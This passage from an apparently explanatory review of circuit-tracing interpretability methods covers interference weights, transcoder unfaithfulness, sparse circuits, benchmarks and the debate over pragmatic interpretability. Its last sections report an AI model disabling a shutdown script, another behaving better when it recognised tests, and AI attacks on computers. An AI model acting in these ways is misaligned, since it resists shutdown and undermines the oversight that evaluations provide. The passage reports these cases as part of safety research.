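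$$V_{s\to t}=\left(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\mathbf{d}_s^{(\ell)}\right)^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t$$

This is the effective weight from an attribution graph without the routes through attention heads.

A large virtual weight may never affect anything. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Researchers call such connections interference weights. In 18L, many of the strongest connections for a feature that names a game had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues also checked a larger sample of features on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active at the same time.

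They therefore adjust each weight by how often the features are active together:

$$V^{\text{adj}}_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\,V_{s\to t}$$

With this adjustment, a weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, and many more of the game feature's top connections make sense. But the adjustment also removes real suppressive connections, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it. A map of adjusted weights could leave out connections like those that stop Claude from declining questions about famous people.

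*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an earlier article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes these weights as real connections that are essentially noise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrates them in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Given "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", this model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

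The researchers measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's average prediction error (its loss) rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. Suppose one connection adds 5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.00001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3. The variances are about 0.00025 and 0.21, so the second connection is about 840 times as effective, even though it adds less to the logit.

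In the tiny model, the "utions" weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations. But for a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest raw weights were already sensible and helpful. Raw weights can be informative, but their size alone doesn't show which ones matter. Effectiveness is also an imperfect filter, because only the most effective weights were reliably helpful and some moderately effective ones were harmful.

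The model was still too complex to read after interference was removed. Its connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, written out separately, come to about 331 million weights. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. The larger cut still left about 50 million weights. Nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so the researchers doubt that a better filter would leave far fewer. They think a different set of units is more promising.

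Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to calculate even for this model, and neither measure scales easily to the largest models. When a paper on a large model relies on prompt-independent weights, a reader should check whether the connected features are ever active together and whether changing one affects the other. A missing connection is weak evidence that no interaction exists, especially if the researchers filtered the weights by joint activity.

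### When the graph is used to validate its own labels

Probe prompting automates the labelling and grouping of features. A language model picks out the concepts in a prompt and writes related prompts, usually four or five, that vary them. Fixed rules then name each feature according to where it is most active across these prompts, and group features that share a name and role. For example, the rules label one feature in the Dallas graph "say capital" because on the other prompts it peaks on the word just before "capital", which may be "is", "the" or "as". On the Dallas prompt alone, the feature looks like a detector for "is", because it is most active on that word.

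The first version of the method, from November 2025, relied on graph scores and on whether the features behaved consistently across related prompts, and did not yet include interventions. Neither the scores nor the consistency shows that the labels are correct. Swapping the labels "Texas" and "capital" would not change the graph scores, and consistent activity is evidence only of when a feature is active.

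An explanation can have a high replacement score and still be unreadable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph containing all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, though no person could follow it. Scores are therefore useful for comparing transcoders only when the transcoders have similar numbers of active features.

By June 2026, Birardi and Paulo had added their 44,596 interventions. They also compared automatic labels with human ones, using the hand-made Dallas diagram. They tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin":

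| Features used | States for which the answer became "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential features, about 100 at a time | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to show that either kind of label is better. The comparison between human and automatic labels is also only partial. No human diagrams existed for the other 49 states, so the researchers used automatic groups to suppress the original answer in both cases.

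These results are much better evidence for the labels than graph scores are, but they don't establish the order of the steps. A swap counted as a success if it worked with any combination of the city, state and capital groups. Success with the capital group alone gives no evidence of a Texas step. To test that step, a researcher would have to report the results of swaps that changed only the state group and check whether those swaps activated the features for the new capital.

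Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism. They tuned the labelling rules on a few trial circuits and did not measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds. All four of their subjects involve two-step factual recall in one small model, so it is unclear whether the method would work for rhyming or refusal.

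## Measuring the methods: known mechanisms, benchmarks and practical use

Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic labels with human ones, but not with the mechanism inside Gemma, which nobody knows. Almost every published circuit has this problem. One solution is to test a method on a model whose algorithm somebody chose in advance.

### Models built around a known algorithm

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each operation in its programming language corresponds to an attention head or an MLP layer, so the programmer knows where every step happens. The compiled circuits that passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests came from models of this kind.

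Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, because each quantity gets its own place in the residual stream. A method may work well on them and still fail on a model that packs many concepts into the same neurons. The models in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, are trained instead. During training, the researchers swap the activations assigned to one step of an algorithm between two inputs, and penalise the model if its output differs from the algorithm's. They also penalise it if swapping activations outside the intended circuit changes the output.

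A search method is simple to score when the circuit is known. Suppose a model has 100 connections, the algorithm uses 10 of them, and the method selects 12, of which 8 are correct. The method has found 80% of the circuit and wrongly included 4 of the other 90 connections, or 4.4%. Varying the method's threshold changes both rates, and the AUROC summarises the trade-off between them.

This score gives the same weight to a connection that carries the whole signal and one that barely matters, and it doesn't measure what any part computes. The correct circuit also depends on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with their compiled model.

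### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Known mechanisms are also useful for testing transcoders. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these neurons.

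Olah then made one input, $p$, appear repeatedly in the training data. It has a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this input alone:

$$\mathbf{y} \mathrel{+}= \mathbf{p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input, $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs 1 in each of the three positions. This output is correct and uses one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But if the third input drops to 0, this feature switches off, even though the correct output in the first two positions is still 1.

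The original network does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder memorised something that the network didn't. An attribution graph for $p$ would show the first output depending on all three inputs, when it depends on only one. The reconstruction error would not reveal this mistake. In Olah's experiments, whether such features formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Repeating $p$ in 5% of the data was enough to produce such a feature.

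A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Comparing full Jacobians would be very expensive, so Olah compared their effects on random vectors $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\left\|J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\right\|^2$$

Adding this to the training objective removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three inputs remained slightly distorted. The method may work less well in real models. If neurons represent several concepts at once, part of the Jacobian is a side effect of that overlap, and a good transcoder shouldn't copy that part. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

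An ordinary transcoder can stray only so far from the model's own computation, because it has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because a single feature can replace computation that the model spreads over several layers.

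*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. Training might favour this because it takes fewer features. If one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin", separate transcoders need a feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the later one.

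In this example the graph would lose a real step and gain a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues' graph of Claude does include a "Texas" step, so the transcoder didn't remove it entirely. But the graph also has a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", and this kind of error would produce such a shortcut. Their swap of "Texas" for "California" doesn't show whether the shortcut exists in Claude or only in the transcoder.

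### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Tests on toy models don't show whether a method works on a model that nobody designed. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found, in 2023, MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

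The company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active on each token. It built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features most strongly connected to the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible end year.

Several features were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, including one that responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But their effects on the answer differed from those of the known neurons. The feature with the strongest connection to "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted end years from just above 10 to about 30. The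 researchers also found features for whether a number is odd or even, which they hadn't expected.

The method partly succeeded. It found relevant features from one prompt without any knowledge of the earlier work, but it divided the computation differently. A neuron that works for all starting years may correspond to many features that each cover a narrow range. If so, the features' combined effect should match the neuron's, and adding up the effects of all the active features for each starting year would test this. The earlier account is also an imperfect standard for comparison, since the greater-than circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

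### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to be easier to interpret, instead of using a substitute to explain one that is hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

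The researchers wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They replaced the activation of each part outside the circuit with its average over the training text. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Ablating only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

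The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines which kind of mark closes the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could conceivably have found this mechanism by reading the weights without choosing a task first.

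A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and it led to a prediction about the full model. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This average shrinks as the list gets longer. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

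Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The model did fail, even without any pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers hadn't used these inputs to find the circuit.

These models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations, but they call those results preliminary. As with a transcoder, it would be unclear whether the sparse model uses the same mechanism as the original.

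Weight-sparse models may allow explanations at a finer level. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of these models' nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

### When a readable circuit is unfaithful

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked readable. But several tests suggested that the search for a small circuit could produce a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

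One test searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough that researchers could mistake it for a real finding.

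In other cases, parts changed their role once the rest of the model was removed. For the pronoun task, one head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. It gave the right answer in the circuit only because the parts it copied from produced almost no output for tokens other than names.

The clearest evidence came from prompts that mentioned two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by producing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. That rule fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required performance, and many of those found only a circuit that was almost always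 wrong when the genders matched.

The replication ablated parts by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The replication's author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 more nodes. Because of this difference, the results don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, and the successful prediction about long lists supports at least one of them. The results still show that optimising for a small circuit with a low loss isn't a reliable way to find the model's mechanism. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the excluded parts, because a search that always removes all of them can exploit errors that happen to cancel.

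### A shared benchmark

Studies of circuits use different models, tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell which search method is best. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit localization track tests methods that find the parts or connections responsible for a task. Its other track, causal variable localization, tests methods that look for the activations representing an intermediate variable, such as distributed alignment search, and scores these methods with interchange interventions.

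The circuit track has 12 combinations of task and model:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Simple multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Easier science questions | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Harder science questions | Llama 3.1 8B |

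A method ranks all the parts or connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, replaces the rest with their values on a paired prompt, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness. It repeats this at ten sizes, ending with the full model. The main score, called CPR, is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \sum_{i} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{i+1}-p_i)\,\big(F(p_i)+F(p_{i+1})\big)$$

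Here $p_i$ is the share of parts kept and $F(p_i)$ is the faithfulness at that size. A method whose circuits matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score 0.999.

As of September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) had the top score on the benchmark's secret test set, 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Both scores are far above 0.999, which is possible only because many of the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does.

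The method learns an importance score $s_H$ for each part $H$. At every training step, it picks a random number of parts to keep, $k$, and gives each part a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method sets $c_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$. A part with weight 0.7 gets 70% of its normal value plus 30% of its value on the paired prompt. The method then adjusts the importance scores to improve the result. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method learns one ranking that works for circuits of every size, and each larger circuit contains the smaller ones.

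Arora and colleagues themselves point out two faults in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. Half the area comes from circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model, while those containing less than 10% account for less than a tenth. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because the last circuit is the whole model.

Together, these faults can put the worse of two methods first:

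| Share of parts kept | Method A's faithfulness | Method B's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR | 0.999 | 1.45 |

Method B ranks above Method A, even though Method A finds a perfect circuit using a thousandth of the model. Method B finds no circuit until it can keep more than a tenth of the model, and the circuit it then finds exaggerates the behaviour.

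Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness. It counts how often a circuit ranks the right token above the paired prompt's answer, so the score at each circuit size can't exceed 1. It also gives equal weight to each tenfold change in size. Their method did well by this measure too. The method's rankings also transferred between related tasks, which is some evidence that it isn't just fitting a particular set of prompts.

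A high score on either measure doesn't show what the selected parts do, or that they do the same thing in the full model. This is a bigger concern for this method than for simple patching, because this method trains on the same logit difference that CPR rewards. A secret test set prevents the method from memorising the test prompts, but wouldn't detect the kind of circuit found for the nonsense pronoun task. The benchmark would be more useful if it also included running the method on a nonsense task and checking whether its circuits fail on the same prompts as the full model.

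The researchers also used the method to find which weight changes from chat training make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the model's weights to their values before that training was enough to remove refusals while preserving its other abilities. This result does not show how the weights produce a refusal.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

An incomplete explanation can also be useful, for instance if it helps people detect a wrong answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution graphs can be used to identify mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

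The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders and built a graph for each reasoning step. They summarised each graph with numbers, such as how many features it contained, how strongly those features were active, which layers they came from and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct, and compared the classifier with ten simpler methods, including the probability of the chosen token and probes trained on the model's activations.

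| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, best simpler method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, best activation probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Correct steps wrongly flagged when catching 95% of errors, graph classifier | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| The same, best simpler method | 88% | 63% | 86% |

The graphs contained useful information, and they reduced false alarms most on arithmetic. But the classifier would work poorly as an error detector in practice. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so 100,000 such steps would contain about 200 errors. Catching 190 of them would mean wrongly flagging about 79,000 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues don't propose it as a practical tool, because building the graphs takes too much computation. They also found that the patterns that signal an error differ between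 kinds of task.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues applied a similar idea to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They compared graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three question sets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and influence spread over more tokens. Those for incorrect answers were more fragmented, and a few tokens dominated them. Correct answers also drew more on the middle layers, and incorrect ones more on the early layers.

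Guo and colleagues interpret this as deeper processing of the question and evidence. The pattern fits, but differences in question difficulty or answer length could also change the graphs' shapes. Balancing the number of correct and incorrect answers doesn't control for either. A fair test would compare answers of similar length to questions of similar difficulty, and check whether the graphs improve a classifier that already uses difficulty and length.

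Even excellent predictions of a model's errors wouldn't show that the arrows in its graphs are right. If a model activates many features weakly when it is uncertain, its graphs will have more nodes, and a classifier could predict errors by counting them even if every arrow were wrong. Zhao and colleagues' classifier also receives the probability of the output token, which carries information about confidence without any graph. The weak results of simpler methods suggest that confidence doesn't fully explain the classifier's performance, but most of those methods reduce a step to a single number, while the classifier can combine dozens.

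One could test the connections by shuffling them, keeping the same nodes and activations, and retraining the classifier. If it did just as well, the connections contributed nothing to the prediction. Worse performance would mean that they carry information about errors, though they might still misstate which feature causes which.

Interventions provide more direct evidence, and both teams tried them. Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual transcoder features. Guo and colleagues reduced errors by strengthening the question's influence on the answer. These results support claims about the features and influences that the researchers changed, but the classifier's success adds little to that support. Strengthening the question's influence might also reduce errors regardless of what caused them. Comparing Guo and colleagues' intervention with repeating the question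 in the prompt would help test that possibility.

### Useful tools or complete explanations

The need for such comparisons is central to a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

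Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. They judged the autoencoders by how accurately a given number of features reproduced a model's activations, and they improved that score without learning how much error would be acceptable for any purpose. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on the features to handle unfamiliar text better, but this was mostly false. The features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but collecting suitable examples worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

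The team also succeeded with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Finding a circuit for this behaviour would have taken far more work and might have added little.

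In another case, changing a model's activations was essential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than this simpler form of steering.

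Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that reverse engineering networks will succeed, and they don't say that others should stop trying. They also accept tasks that test understanding directly, such as making a prediction that could turn out false. But they hold work on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because it may uncover quirks that larger models don't share. Much of the evidence about how well circuit methods work comes from small models like these.

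*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard selects for work that beats the baseline, whether or not it produces any understanding, because looking inside a model takes more effort than testing it from outside and both have to compete on the same task. One reader of DeepMind's post made a related objection, that people rarely know in advance what a major scientific discovery will be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

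Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, has since changed its priorities too (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the causes of incidents such as attacks by AI systems on real computers.

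One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the case for simple baselines. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown, but this method may not be enough for models that write out less of their reasoning. Comparisons between internal methods and simple ones therefore have to be repeated on new models.

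Researchers who still want complete explanations worry instead that partial ones can't be trusted when it matters. Gao and colleagues argue that methods based on learned features hide computations that nobody fully understands, so the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researcher's choice of features. Their stated goal is to understand all of a model's computations, down to individual weights. Olah is concerned that a substitute with a different mechanism may match the model on familiar text but behave differently elsewhere, so it couldn't provide the explanations people hope to trust deeply.

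The bracket-counting circuit partly supports both sides. It is a complete account of a small mechanism, and it passed the kind of test that Nanda and colleagues ask for by predicting a failure that might not have occurred. Someone could have found the same failure without looking inside the model by trying lists of many lengths, but they would have had to think of testing length, which the circuit gave a reason to do.
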